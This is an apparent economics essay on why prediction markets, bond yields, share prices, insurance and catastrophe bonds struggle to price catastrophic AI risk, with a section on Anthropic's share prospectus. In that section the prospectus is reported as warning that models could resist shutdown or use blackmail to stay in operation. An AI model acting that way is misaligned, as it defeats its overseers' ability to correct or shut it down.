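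A wrong price can persist when betting against it ties up too much money for too little return, as happened on the exchange Polymarket with bets on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* reports that traders wagered more than $100,000 in three days and the price of Yes settled at about 3 percent. Someone could have won $13,000 by betting No, but this would have tied up more than $1 million until the end of the year, and Treasury bonds paid better. By the end of the year people had staked about $3.3 million, and a bet on No had returned 5.5 percent a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026).

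The buyers of Yes may have expected the No holders to later need cash for other bets and sell at a loss. A similar trade had worked before the 2024 US election. Contracts on Kamala Harris winning safe Republican states such as Kentucky rose from about 0.3 cents in late October to about 1.5 cents on election day, because traders wanted their money back to bet elsewhere. When Polymarket offered the contract on Christ's return again for 2026, its price rose instead because traders had started betting on whether it would pass 5 percent and were pushing it up to win that second bet, Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* reports.

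Hardly any trader seems to have expected the event, yet it traded at 3 percent, as high as the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 in the 2022 tournament. A real market on AI extinction could trade at the same price whether the experts or the superforecasters were right.

### Taking the money first

A pessimist can avoid the problem by taking the money now and repaying it only if humanity survives. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects AI to cause human extinction. A reader of Caplan's account (Econlib, 2017) pointed out that the bet's value also depended on real interest rates and on whether both men would remember to settle in 2030.

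Suppose a skeptic pays a pessimist $100 today and will get $200 back in ten years if the world still exists. For the pessimist, this is a loan at about 7 percent a year. If a bank would lend the same amount at 5 percent, the pessimist would do better to borrow from the bank, however likely extinction seems. The skeptic also has to consider whether the pessimist will be able to pay. In the discussion of one such bet, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn said that he had offered to bet up to $250,000 and could sell a rental house to pay if he lost. He also thought a smaller bet would have less impact, so the stake partly reflects a wish for attention.

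Chow and colleagues suggested in their post on interest rates that people who expect extinction should borrow. With a 50 percent chance of extinction next year and an interest rate of zero, someone who borrows $10 expects to repay only $5. But few lenders make large, long loans without collateral, and for most people a mortgage is the only way to borrow on this scale.

The gain from borrowing may also be small. One reader of the post imagined a person with $5 million to spend over 50 years who learns the world has a 50 percent chance of ending within five years. If doubling her spending always adds the same amount to her well-being and interest rates are zero, her best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that, instead of a steady $100,000. The change is worth about as much to her as a 3 percent rise in spending. She might reasonably not bother, and if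 most people did the same, fear of extinction would raise interest rates less than the standard formula predicts.

### Betting against long-term bonds

A bet on higher interest rates can pay off before an extinction-level catastrophe. The trader sells long-term government bonds short, hoping that yields will rise. A bond's duration measures how much its price responds to its yield. With a duration of 20, a one-percentage-point rise in the yield cuts the price by about 20 percent, and the short seller keeps the difference.

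The trader has to pay to keep the position open in the meantime. One reader of the post looked into shorting a fund of inflation-linked US bonds with a duration of about 20 years and found that the fee for borrowing its shares had ranged from 4 to 6.4 percent a year. The table uses a 5 percent fee on a $100 position. It leaves out the interest the trader pays on the borrowed bonds and earns on the cash from selling them.

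| What happens | Change in bond price | Fees | Trader's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields rise one point after one year | $20 gain | $5 | $15 gain |
| Yields rise one point after five years | $20 gain | $25 | $5 loss |
| Yields fall one point, and the trader gives up after a year | $20 loss | $5 | $25 loss |
| Catastrophe comes before yields rise | None | Irrelevant | Nothing to collect |

A trader who sees the risk profits only if other investors soon come to the same view. Chow and colleagues thought the trade would fail in this way only if AI killed everyone before the market could react. A reader objected that the market could react, but too late for the profit to be useful. A large profit a week before extinction would buy very little and could not pay for preventing the disaster in time.

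Even if all investors adopted one of the probabilities that forecasters disagree about, the bet would hardly be worth making. If they adopted the concerned group's 20 percent estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100, real yields would rise by about 0.29 percentage points and the short seller would earn about 6 percent, which the fees would use up in 14 months. If they adopted the tournament experts' 3 percent estimate, the short seller would earn less than 1 percent. The trade makes sense mainly for someone who expects investors to start fearing extinction within a few years or to start expecting explosive growth.

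Large investors can bet on interest rates more cheaply with futures, contracts to trade at a set price on a later date. But another reader spent nearly two months trying to sell a futures contract on December 2032 interest rates and concluded that nobody was paying attention to it. Contracts for 2029 were easier to trade.

Some people who followed the post's advice would have made money. When US rates reached their highest level in 16 years, a reader noted that a fund making triple-leveraged bets against long-term Treasury bonds had gained more than 60 percent. The gain does not show that investors had changed their minds about AI. Chow and colleagues had attributed the rise in yields during 2022 to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy. Those forces could just as easily have ruined a trader who was right about AI.

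### Arbitrage with other people's money

Textbook arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, making a profit without capital or risk. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argued that real arbitrage nearly always needs capital and usually carries risk. A small number of specialists do most of it, using their clients' money.

Suppose a fund manager uses all $100 million of clients' money to back a bet against long-term bonds. Yields then fall by one point, and the fund loses $20 million. The bet is now more attractive because yields have further to rise. But the clients cannot tell whether the manager was unlucky or wrong, and some withdraw their money. The manager has to buy back bonds to pay them, which pushes bond prices even higher. This is why Shleifer and Vishny concluded that arbitrage can fail when prices are furthest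 from their proper value.

A bet on AI catastrophe would suit such a fund badly because it might lose money for ten years before anyone could tell whether it was sound, and few clients would wait that long. However, limits to arbitrage explain only why a wrong price might last. Bond yields would be wrong in the first place only if other investors had misjudged AI, and a fund's inability to bet against them is not evidence that they have.

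### When optimists set the price

If pessimists cannot easily sell a share short, they can only avoid buying it, so optimists set the price. The economist Edward Miller described this additional problem in 1977.

Suppose 100 investors value a company at amounts spread evenly from $50 to $150 a share, and each can buy one of 20 available shares. The 20 most optimistic investors buy them at about $130, although the average valuation is $100. If the valuations ran from $0 to $200, the average would be the same but the price would be $160. Greater disagreement raises the price even if investors are no more optimistic on average.

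If every investor can also borrow one share and sell it at no cost, and valuations range from $50 to $150, the price drops to about $90. At that price, 60 investors want to own a share. They buy the original 20 shares and another 40 that pessimists have borrowed and sold.

The evidence for Miller's model is mixed. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* found that shares were significantly overvalued when investors both disagreed about them and had trouble shorting them. Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis (2006), in *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns*, found that shares with more disagreement among analysts earned higher returns, the opposite of what Miller predicted. They argued that the usual measure of disagreement also picks up analysts' uncertainty. The first study is closer to Miller's argument because it looks at disagreement and short-selling constraints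 together. Large investors can short Treasury bonds fairly easily, so his model has little to do with bond yields.

Betting against a privately held AI laboratory is much harder than betting against a listed company. A private company sells shares to investors it chooses and usually restricts resale, so a pessimist has no shares to borrow and sell short. Until Anthropic listed its shares, someone who thought the company was worth half its reported valuation could only decline to invest. Pessimists could short listed companies with a stake in AI, such as chipmakers and cloud providers, but those share prices also depend on many other things. Shleifer and Vishny's argument applies here in an extreme form, since even a patient fund with plenty of capital would have no way to make the trade.

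Private valuations are not necessarily too high. A laboratory that can raise money at a generous price has a reason to issue more shares, but it may have to accept less optimistic buyers to sell them all. In the example, issuing 50 shares instead of 20 would lower the price from $130 to $100. Professional investors may also bid less because they know that the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the most.

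A stock market listing lets investors short a company, but its share price still may not reflect their fear of extinction. If AI systems become very powerful before they become uncontrollable, the companies that own them will probably report rising profits until shortly before the disaster. Their shares would rise, and a short seller would lose money despite correctly predicting the disaster. One reader who studied the bond trade thought shares in chipmakers were probably a better bet on advanced AI. Someone who fears AI might therefore sensibly buy AI shares, which would push their price up.

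### If traders never think about AI catastrophe

Readers of Chow and colleagues' post also disagreed about whether traders had considered the question at all. One argued that prices reflect only the thinking of people who trade. Share prices reflect good forecasts of company profits because traders study companies closely, and those who do it well get more money to trade with. If no one with much capital has estimated when transformative AI will arrive, bond yields cannot reflect that estimate. Others agreed, noting that share prices were slow to fall in early 2020, after it was clear to anyone paying attention that the coronavirus would become a pandemic.

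Defenders of the post replied that this amounts to rejecting the semi-strong efficient market hypothesis. Warnings about AI are public, and Chow and colleagues had described trades that would profit from them. Traders were also thinking hard about AI, including what ChatGPT might do to internet search. On this view, a few well-funded traders could have corrected yields, and the fact that they didn't suggests they saw no mispricing.

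One reader suggested that traders might ignore the question because they could not profit from the answer. A defender objected that we would then expect to find firms that had studied the trade and rejected it, not firms that had never considered it. But a firm whose clients would not tolerate ten years of losses can rule out a whole class of bets without studying each one. This fits Fama's weaker version of efficiency, in which prices reflect information only to the extent that acting on it is profitable. Bond yields could be efficient in this sense and still contain no estimate of extinction risk.

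The defenders have a better case on explosive growth, because investors who bet on it correctly would survive to spend their profits. Yields would rise by several percentage points if investors came to think such growth likely within a decade, and traders seem less likely to overlook a trade that large for years. It is also harder to claim that investors have never heard of catastrophic AI risk now that Anthropic has mentioned it in a share prospectus, although those who read the warning may not have quantified the risk.

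### Contracts on smaller harms

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* points out that people who overestimate the risk of extinction and bet on it gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens, and perhaps not even then. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested selling tickets to refuges, which holders could use during a disaster. The price of the tickets would rise as people became more afraid of one happening. This could work for a nuclear war, but people would pay little for a ticket if they did not expect the refuge to protect them from a hostile AI.

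The post favors prediction markets on near misses, such as nuclear or biological accidents. These happen repeatedly and people survive them, so optimists and pessimists both lose money when their bets are wrong. A contract might pay out if an AI system causes $100 billion in damage by 2030, but traders would need a trusted judge to decide whether AI was the cause. Polymarket users have complained that the site paid out on a US minerals deal with Ukraine that had not happened.

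Even if markets priced smaller harms perfectly, that would not settle the main disagreement, which is over how likely those harms are to lead to extinction. If the market price implies a 20 percent chance of the $100 billion event, someone who thinks one such event in 50 would lead to extinction should put that risk at 0.4 percent, while someone who thinks it is one in 500 should put it at 0.04 percent. Skeptics and concerned forecasters already agree fairly closely about many near-term events but disagree about what would follow.

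Contracts on the most dangerous events may also be priced too low. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* gives the example of a contract with a 50 percent chance of paying $1, which is worth up to 60 cents to a trader who ignores the loss in a third of the cases where it fails to pay. Traders might similarly ignore futures in which they die. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a serious AI accident happens, the chance of one is 20 percent, and a quarter of such accidents would kill everyone before the contract pays. A trader who counts only the futures with survivors would expect a payout in 15 of 95 cases and pay about 16 cents instead of 20.

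### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Another approach scores forecasts against other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. In reciprocal scoring, organizers divide skilled forecasters into groups and reward each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. If everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the best strategy is to try to be accurate too. The 2022 tournament used this method for its long-range questions.

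*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses three forecasters to illustrate the danger of rewarding agreement. They win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could research the question and all say 500 million, do a quick search and all say 100 million, or do no work and all say zero. Each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. If one forecaster always does the research, and the other two know this and expect research to lead everyone to the same answer, only 500 million remains an equilibrium.

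Forecasters might also copy a bias they expect in others, collude with friends in the other group, or ignore evidence they think the others have missed. A large group is less likely to miss evidence. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that none finds it is about 0.5 percent.

In a mathematical model of the method, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. If T is her own best estimate and M is her guess at what the others will say, her best answer is

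f = (αT + πM) ÷ (α + π)

The model assumes that everyone receives unbiased evidence and has no reason to expect others to answer differently, so T and M are the same and she reports her honest view. That assumption fails for AI extinction because the two camps know they disagree. If T is 3 percent, M is 0.4 percent and the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she should answer 1.05 percent. A larger prize would move her answer closer to the other group's view.

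Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about COVID-19 cases, the weather, oil prices and other outcomes that would be known by the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One could win $100 for accuracy, another could win $100 for matching the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. The table gives median errors relative to the average of the group with no incentive, so lower numbers are better.

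| Group | Error of central forecast | Error across the whole range forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, people who tried to match the superforecasters did as well as those who tried to match real outcomes. They did slightly worse when the test covered the full range of outcomes they considered possible (p = 0.03), but better than the unrewarded group on both measures. The results are encouraging for short-run questions, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that the participants predicted a separate panel of proven forecasters, not a group that was also trying to predict the participants. The superforecasters were trying to match real outcomes. The experiment therefore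 did not test whether two groups can find the truth when neither will ever learn the answer.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that ends after a random number of forecasts and pays nearly everyone according to how close their forecast was to the last one. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and so should know more than anyone before. For extinction, however, even the last forecaster cannot observe the outcome, and may share everyone else's mistakes.

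### The 2025 dispute over the LEAP question

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, a similar question. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each one best matched reality. The average expert predicted 23 percent for rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

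The average vote an expert predicts can differ widely from the probability that expert gives the outcome. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 12 percent chance, and expects 80 percent of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15 percent if it does not. This expert should predict an average vote of about 23 percent. An expert who gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance but expects those shares to be 70 and 3 percent should predict about the same vote. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, so some of the answers may have been probabilities instead of predicted votes.

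The institute corrected its wording but defended the question because people may still disagree in 2030 about which description came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It also said that the error, which affected only one of 18 questions, had little effect on its main findings. The critics suggested asking panelists for their own probabilities as well as their predictions of the vote. The institute would still have a question it can score, and the added answers would show what the experts believe.

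## Losses that developers and shareholders do not bear

If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to collect on a bet. Many people would survive a smaller disaster, but most of its victims would own no part of the company that caused it. Economists call such a loss an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no say in the decision. The classic example is a factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river and leaves the towns downstream to pay for clean water.

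Experts seem to think that those responsible for AI risks are not those most exposed to them. This was a finding of a 2025 Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered the same questions several times and saw the group's earlier answers in between. The finding is based on opinions rather than measured losses, but company law gives good reason to expect this mismatch.

### The judgment-proof problem

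Courts can correct an externality by making the company pay for the harm. A factory that owes the towns it pollutes for every dollar of damage will stop dumping whenever stopping is cheaper than paying. The legal scholar and economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 how this remedy fails when a company is judgment-proof, or unable to pay for the harm it causes. Bankruptcy ends the company's debts, and under limited liability shareholders can lose what they invested, but victims cannot claim the shareholders' houses or savings.

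Let p be the chance of a disaster, L the harm it would do, and W the most the company can pay. The company's expected liability is

p × min(L, W)

where min(L, W) means the smaller of the two. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, L is $5 trillion and W is $1 trillion. Society's expected loss is $500 million, but the company's is only $100 million. The other $400 million falls on people outside the company.

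This affects which precautions the company takes. A safety measure that costs $200 million and removes the risk would be a bargain for society, but it would cost shareholders twice what it saved them. Another measure might leave the probability unchanged but cut the harm from $5 trillion to $2 trillion. On average, that would save society $300 million and shareholders nothing, because the company would go bankrupt either way. Judgment-proof companies therefore have especially little reason to pay for emergency plans that limit the damage after something goes wrong.

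### When rare disasters are cheaper than frequent accidents

Shares in such a company resemble a call option, which is the right to buy something later at a fixed price. The option holder profits if the value rises above that price and does not have to buy if it stays below. Shareholders likewise keep whatever is left after the company pays its debts, and do not have to cover the shortfall if the debts exceed its assets. A wider range of possible outcomes makes an option more valuable, because its holder gets all of a larger gain but does not bear all of a larger loss.

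The table shows four risks that a company worth $1 trillion might run.

| Chance of disaster | Harm | Society's expected loss | Shareholders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 2% | $5 trillion | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| 1% | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

Society loses the same amount on average in every row, but shareholders would gain $99 billion by exchanging the 10 percent risk for the 0.1 percent risk. A developer could make this exchange unintentionally, for example by fixing the small failures that customers complain about while giving its models more control over critical systems.

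The formula leaves out some reasons for a developer to be careful. A moderate accident can cost shareholders more than it costs the victims. If a model does $50 billion of damage and governments respond by banning the company's products, shareholders could lose $1 trillion, 20 times the harm. Many shareholders also have other investments. Someone whose pension fund holds the whole stock market would lose money on hundreds of companies if an AI disaster damaged the economy, so she should want more caution than the developer's own share price would justify.

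Executives would also die in an extinction-level disaster, but this gives them only a weak financial reason to prevent one. Suppose a chief executive values her own life at $100 million, ten times the figure used earlier for the value of a statistical life. She would then value avoiding a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction at $10,000, far less than she might earn from a successful model.

Much of the benefit of developers' work also goes to other people. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created in the second half of the 20th century. If a new model earns its developer $1 billion and is worth $10 billion to other people, society should accept an expected loss of $500 million to have it. The developer would be right to release the model, even though it ignored most of the risk. But it would still spend too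 little on safety, because society would be even better off if it also paid for the $200 million measure.

### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published a 335-page prospectus for its share sale, with 93 pages on risk. SpaceX, which went public in June, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk, according to Mint. These disclosures are meant for investors, so Anthropic described dangers to humanity largely as dangers to its business. For example, it warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. It said this could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation, which "could adversely affect our business". It also warned that a serious incident at another developer could hurt it through public backlash and new regulation.

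A prospectus mainly describes what shareholders could lose and need not estimate the harm to anyone else. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic's dangers were "not an ordinary technology risk" but a governance issue that could affect society.

The prospectus gives less attention to catastrophe than the number of pages suggests. A close reading in the newsletter thezvi found only brief mentions of existential risk and accused Anthropic of playing down the danger. Much of the risk section covers ordinary business problems, such as local opposition to data centers and dependence on a few large customers. But Anthropic also gave investors some specific warnings, including that models could resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation, and that flaws in one model could pass to its successors and be hard to detect.

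Anthropic also explained why it could owe a lot of money after an accident. Its contracts limit what customers can claim, but it warned that these limits may not be "enforceable or adequate" when autonomous agents cause harm, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Courts have not settled whether an agent's action counts as a product, a service or something else. Sellers's *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports that the company has also given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Advocacy groups have sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

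Even an uncapped promise is worth no more than the company can pay. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures in thezvi's review, and the Hindustan Times reports that it expected about $79 billion more from the share sale. The total of about $211 billion, before subtracting any spending since June, would cover about 4 percent of a $5 trillion loss. Anthropic has also agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, so the victims of a disaster would have to compete with other creditors.

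The company's market value is far higher than $211 billion because investors expect large future profits. A catastrophe that closed the company would destroy those profits, so victims could not collect them, but shareholders would still lose the full market value. Fear of that loss can deter a company from taking risks even when it could compensate very few of its victims.

Public shareholders have little say in how much risk Anthropic takes. The seven founders control a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. This could help, because the founders and trustees can turn down profits that ordinary shareholders would want. It also means the public has to rely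 on their judgment, and thezvi's reviewer thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

### What a correct share price would include

Investors bought the shares eagerly despite the warnings. The offering price was $83, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had expected, and the shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that they fell as low as $73.85 on November 25, then climbed to a record $122.18 on December 3.

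CNA valued the company at about $1.63 trillion at the record price. The figure of about $2 trillion from the first day of trading was higher because it included shares that employees may receive through options and stock awards.

Between November 25 and December 3, the share price rose by 65 percent. Investors had been able to read the risk warnings for a month by then, so news of Anthropic's catastrophic risks cannot explain the rise. Price movements this large could easily hide a correct discount for catastrophe. At $122.18 a share, a single 1-in-10,000 chance of losing everything lowers the expected value by about one cent, and a 1 percent chance lowers it by $1.22.

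A risk that recurs every year matters more than a one-time risk. Suppose the interest rate is 4 percentage points higher than the growth rate of a company's dividend. Investors would then pay 25 times the annual dividend if the company faced no catastrophic risk. A 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe lowers the price as much as a 1-point rise in the interest rate, so they should pay only 20 times the dividend. An annual risk of 1 in 10,000 would lower the price only to 24.9 times the dividend.

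The correct share price leaves out the harm to other people. If a trader discovered that a disaster big enough to bankrupt the company would be 100 times worse than everyone thought, but no more likely, the trader would have no reason to sell any shares.

The risk of catastrophe is hard to infer from the price of Anthropic's debt, even though lenders, unlike shareholders, can lose their money in a disaster without sharing in the profits if all goes well. According to thezvi, the company's junior debt, which it would repay only after other debts, yielded about 8.5 percent. Lenders demand this return to cover every cause of default, including weak demand and the cost of computing power. A 1-in-10,000 annual chance of catastrophe would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the yield.

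### Insurance for ordinary AI accidents

Insurers could in principle price the harm that share prices leave out. An insurer covering the full $5 trillion in the example would have to charge at least $500 million a year, and it could offer a lower premium to a developer that took more care. A judgment-proof company would not buy this policy voluntarily, as Shavell also pointed out. It would pay $500 million to avoid an expected liability of $100 million, and most of the benefit would go to the victims.

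Insurers may not sell this cover anyway. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that an AI catastrophe could be too large for any single insurer, and possibly for the whole insurance industry. It added that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Its insurance had already failed to cover all of a much more ordinary loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, Sellers reports. In 2025, OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk, or 0.006 percent of $5 trillion.

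Insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related claims from the policies they sell to other businesses. In 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were among those that asked US regulators for permission to do so. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions in 49 states. These exclusions were for general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims such as injury and property damage.

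The number of filings shows that insurers want the option of refusing these claims, but not how many policies now exclude them. Bloomberg Law says insurers have made limited use of AI exclusions so far. Many older policies do not mention AI and may still cover losses it causes, but insurers can invoke broader exclusions for cyberattacks, data loss or professional services. An exclusion of claims "arising out of" AI output can rule out far more than an exclusion of claims "for" a particular loss, and may rule out claims for accidents in which AI played only a minor part.

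Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. These can fill gaps in traditional insurance, but some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. That exclusion could rule out much of the technology the customer wants to insure, since Anthropic says developers cannot fully control what a model does.

The history of cyber insurance suggests that this market could grow. Traditional policies once covered cyberattacks without mentioning them. Insurers then wrote exclusions and later sold separate cyber policies, and National Law Review describes AI insurance as following the same path. The comparison works best for accidents common enough for insurers to learn from, such as an agent making unauthorized payments. Insurers can learn much less about catastrophes, which are rarer.

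### Why catastrophic losses are hard to insure

Insurance works well when losses are independent, meaning that one customer's loss does not make another's more likely. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million this year. It expects 100 claims, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, it will hardly ever get more than 130 claims, so it can charge slightly over $10,000 per customer and keep a modest reserve.

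Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and a flaw in it would affect them all at once. There is a 99 percent chance of no claims and a 1 percent chance of $10 billion in claims. Average claims are still $100 million, but the insurer needs access to $10 billion. If investors want an extra 8 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer's costs rise by $800 million. The premium rises from about $10,000 to $90,000, and most customers would rather go uninsured.

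Frontier AI may cause correlated losses, because millions of people and companies use the same few models. Insurers face a similar problem with hurricanes, and they pass part of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers. A reinsurer can balance the risk of Florida hurricanes with that of Japanese earthquakes, since one does not cause the other. Finding risks to balance an AI failure that affects every country at once would be harder.

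Hurricane insurers have more than a century of weather records, whereas experience with last year's AI models may not apply to the next ones. To provide $10 billion of cover against an AI catastrophe, an insurer would need an annual premium of at least $1 million if the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, and at least $100 million if it is 1 in 100. Expert forecasts differ by similar factors. If several insurers compete for the contract, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk will probably win it, so each has reason to add a margin in case its estimate is too low.

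A low premium would not prove that the risk is small either, because insurers have limited liability too. An insurer with $50 billion could sell $5 trillion of cover, pay the premiums to its shareholders in quiet years and go bankrupt after a disaster. Regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to prevent this, which also stops them from offering cover on the scale of the largest AI risks. A payout of $30 billion, which is within the range that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gave for private insurers' capacity, would cover only 0.6 percent of a $5 trillion loss.

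### Stricter liability

Many proposals would first make it easier for victims to win compensation. Victims now usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer took too little care and that this caused the harm. Both are hard to prove if nobody can explain why the system acted as it did. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm even if it had been careful.

Suppose victims in the earlier example have a 20 percent chance of proving negligence. The company's expected liability is then $20 million. Strict liability would raise it to $100 million, but not to $500 million, because the company would still run out of money.

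Strict liability can even lead a judgment-proof company to take less care than it would under a negligence rule. Suppose a precaution costs $70 million and halves the 1-in-10,000 risk, saving society $250 million on average. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the company only $50 million, half of its expected loss of $100 million, so the company would not pay for it. Under a negligence rule that requires the precaution, a company that takes it owes nothing if a disaster happens anyway. The company would then save the full $100 million, so it would take the precaution. This is why Shavell found the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence. But his argument depends on courts being able to recognize proper care and trace the cause of an accident, which they may be unable to do for frontier AI.

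The European Union considered a compromise, the AI Liability Directive, which would in some cases have let courts presume that a developer's fault caused the harm unless the developer showed otherwise. The EU abandoned the proposal for lack of political support. A revised Product Liability Directive remains, but victims must show that a product was defective, and a developer may argue that unpredictable behavior is a property of the technology rather than a defect.

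Courts could also raise the damages for small accidents that could have been much worse, an idea the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has developed. Suppose the flaw behind the possible $5 trillion catastrophe would also cause about 100 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, each doing $100 million of damage. The company could pay only $1 trillion after the catastrophe, leaving $4 trillion uncovered. If courts added one hundredth of this, $40 billion, to the damages for each small accident, the company would face the full social cost while it could still pay.

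However, a court would need to know how many small accidents to expect for each catastrophe, and forecasters disagree by orders of magnitude about such questions. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm, and in this example they would be 400 times as large. A developer facing such penalties would have a strong reason to hide its accidents.

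Recent cases have involved much smaller sums. In Brazil, a court ordered Google to pay 20,000 reais, about $4,000, to a man whom its Gemini model had wrongly identified as the owner of a betting site. A court can therefore hold a developer responsible for what its model writes, but the case is weak evidence of how courts would handle a catastrophe.

### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

A government could instead require developers to buy insurance, as the United States does for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must carry private insurance, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide how to pay for the rest.

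This arrangement guarantees some money and gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. Insurers can also inspect plants and charge more for dangerous ones. A similar pool for AI would be small compared with the largest risks. If five developers each promised $20 billion, the pool would have $100 billion, or 2 percent of a $5 trillion loss. The promises would also be least reliable after a disaster, when the money is most needed, because a disaster at one developer might bankrupt the others.

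Copying the nuclear law's limit on liability could make matters worse. If the company in the example owed at most $16 billion, its expected liability would fall from $100 million to $1.6 million. The limit made more sense in 1957, when Congress wanted to encourage a new industry that private companies hesitated to enter. AI developers have had no trouble raising money.

The government could avoid this by requiring insurance without limiting liability, and by charging developers a fee for the harm that neither they nor their insurers could pay for. In the example, the fee would be 1 in 10,000 times $4 trillion, or $400 million a year. Someone would have to choose the probability, and a fee based on the AI experts' median forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 in the 2022 tournament would be 35 times as large as one based on the superforecasters'. If only one country charged the fee, its developers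 would have a reason to resist it or move, because they would be competing with developers elsewhere who didn't pay it.

Compulsory insurance makes developers more careful only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones. If every developer pays the same premium, a developer that spends more on safety saves nothing on insurance. Insurers would probably rely on outside tests to set premiums, so mistakes in those tests would lead to mistakes in the premiums.

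### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers have used catastrophe bonds since the 1990s to pass the risk of natural disasters to investors. An issuer sells bonds and puts the investors' money in a separate account. If a defined event happens, such as an earthquake above a certain strength, some or all of the money pays for the damage. Otherwise, investors get their money back with interest. The issuer cannot fail to pay, because the money is already in the account.

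A developer could issue similar bonds against accidents caused by its AI systems. Suppose safe bonds yield 4 percent, and a $1 billion AI bond has a 1 percent chance of losing everything within a year. Investors who care only about the average return would demand a yield of about 5.1 percent, or about 6.1 percent if the chance were 2 percent. Cutting the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent would save the developer about $11 million a year, and anyone could infer the investors' estimate of the risk from the yield.

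Under one version of the plan, developers would choose which events trigger a payment. Supporters expect investors to demand higher yields if the triggers are badly defined, which is plausible for vague definitions because investors would be unsure when they will lose their money. But investors should like a narrow definition, because it makes a payment less likely. A bond that pays only after a very specific accident would be cheap to issue but useless to victims. Regulators would probably have to set minimum standards for the triggers.

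Even a well-defined trigger can work badly. The World Bank sold pandemic bonds in 2017 with a trigger based partly on the number of deaths and the spread of a disease between countries. They did not pay out for the coronavirus until the spring of 2020, after it had spread around the world. An AI trigger would also require deciding whether an AI system caused the damage.

Catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with the stock market. An AI catastrophe might cause share prices to crash, so investors would lose money on the bonds just when their other investments were doing badly. They would demand a higher yield for that risk, so the yield would not reflect the probability of an accident alone. Like the prices of the prediction-market contracts discussed earlier, the bonds' yields also could not be used to estimate the risk of extinction.

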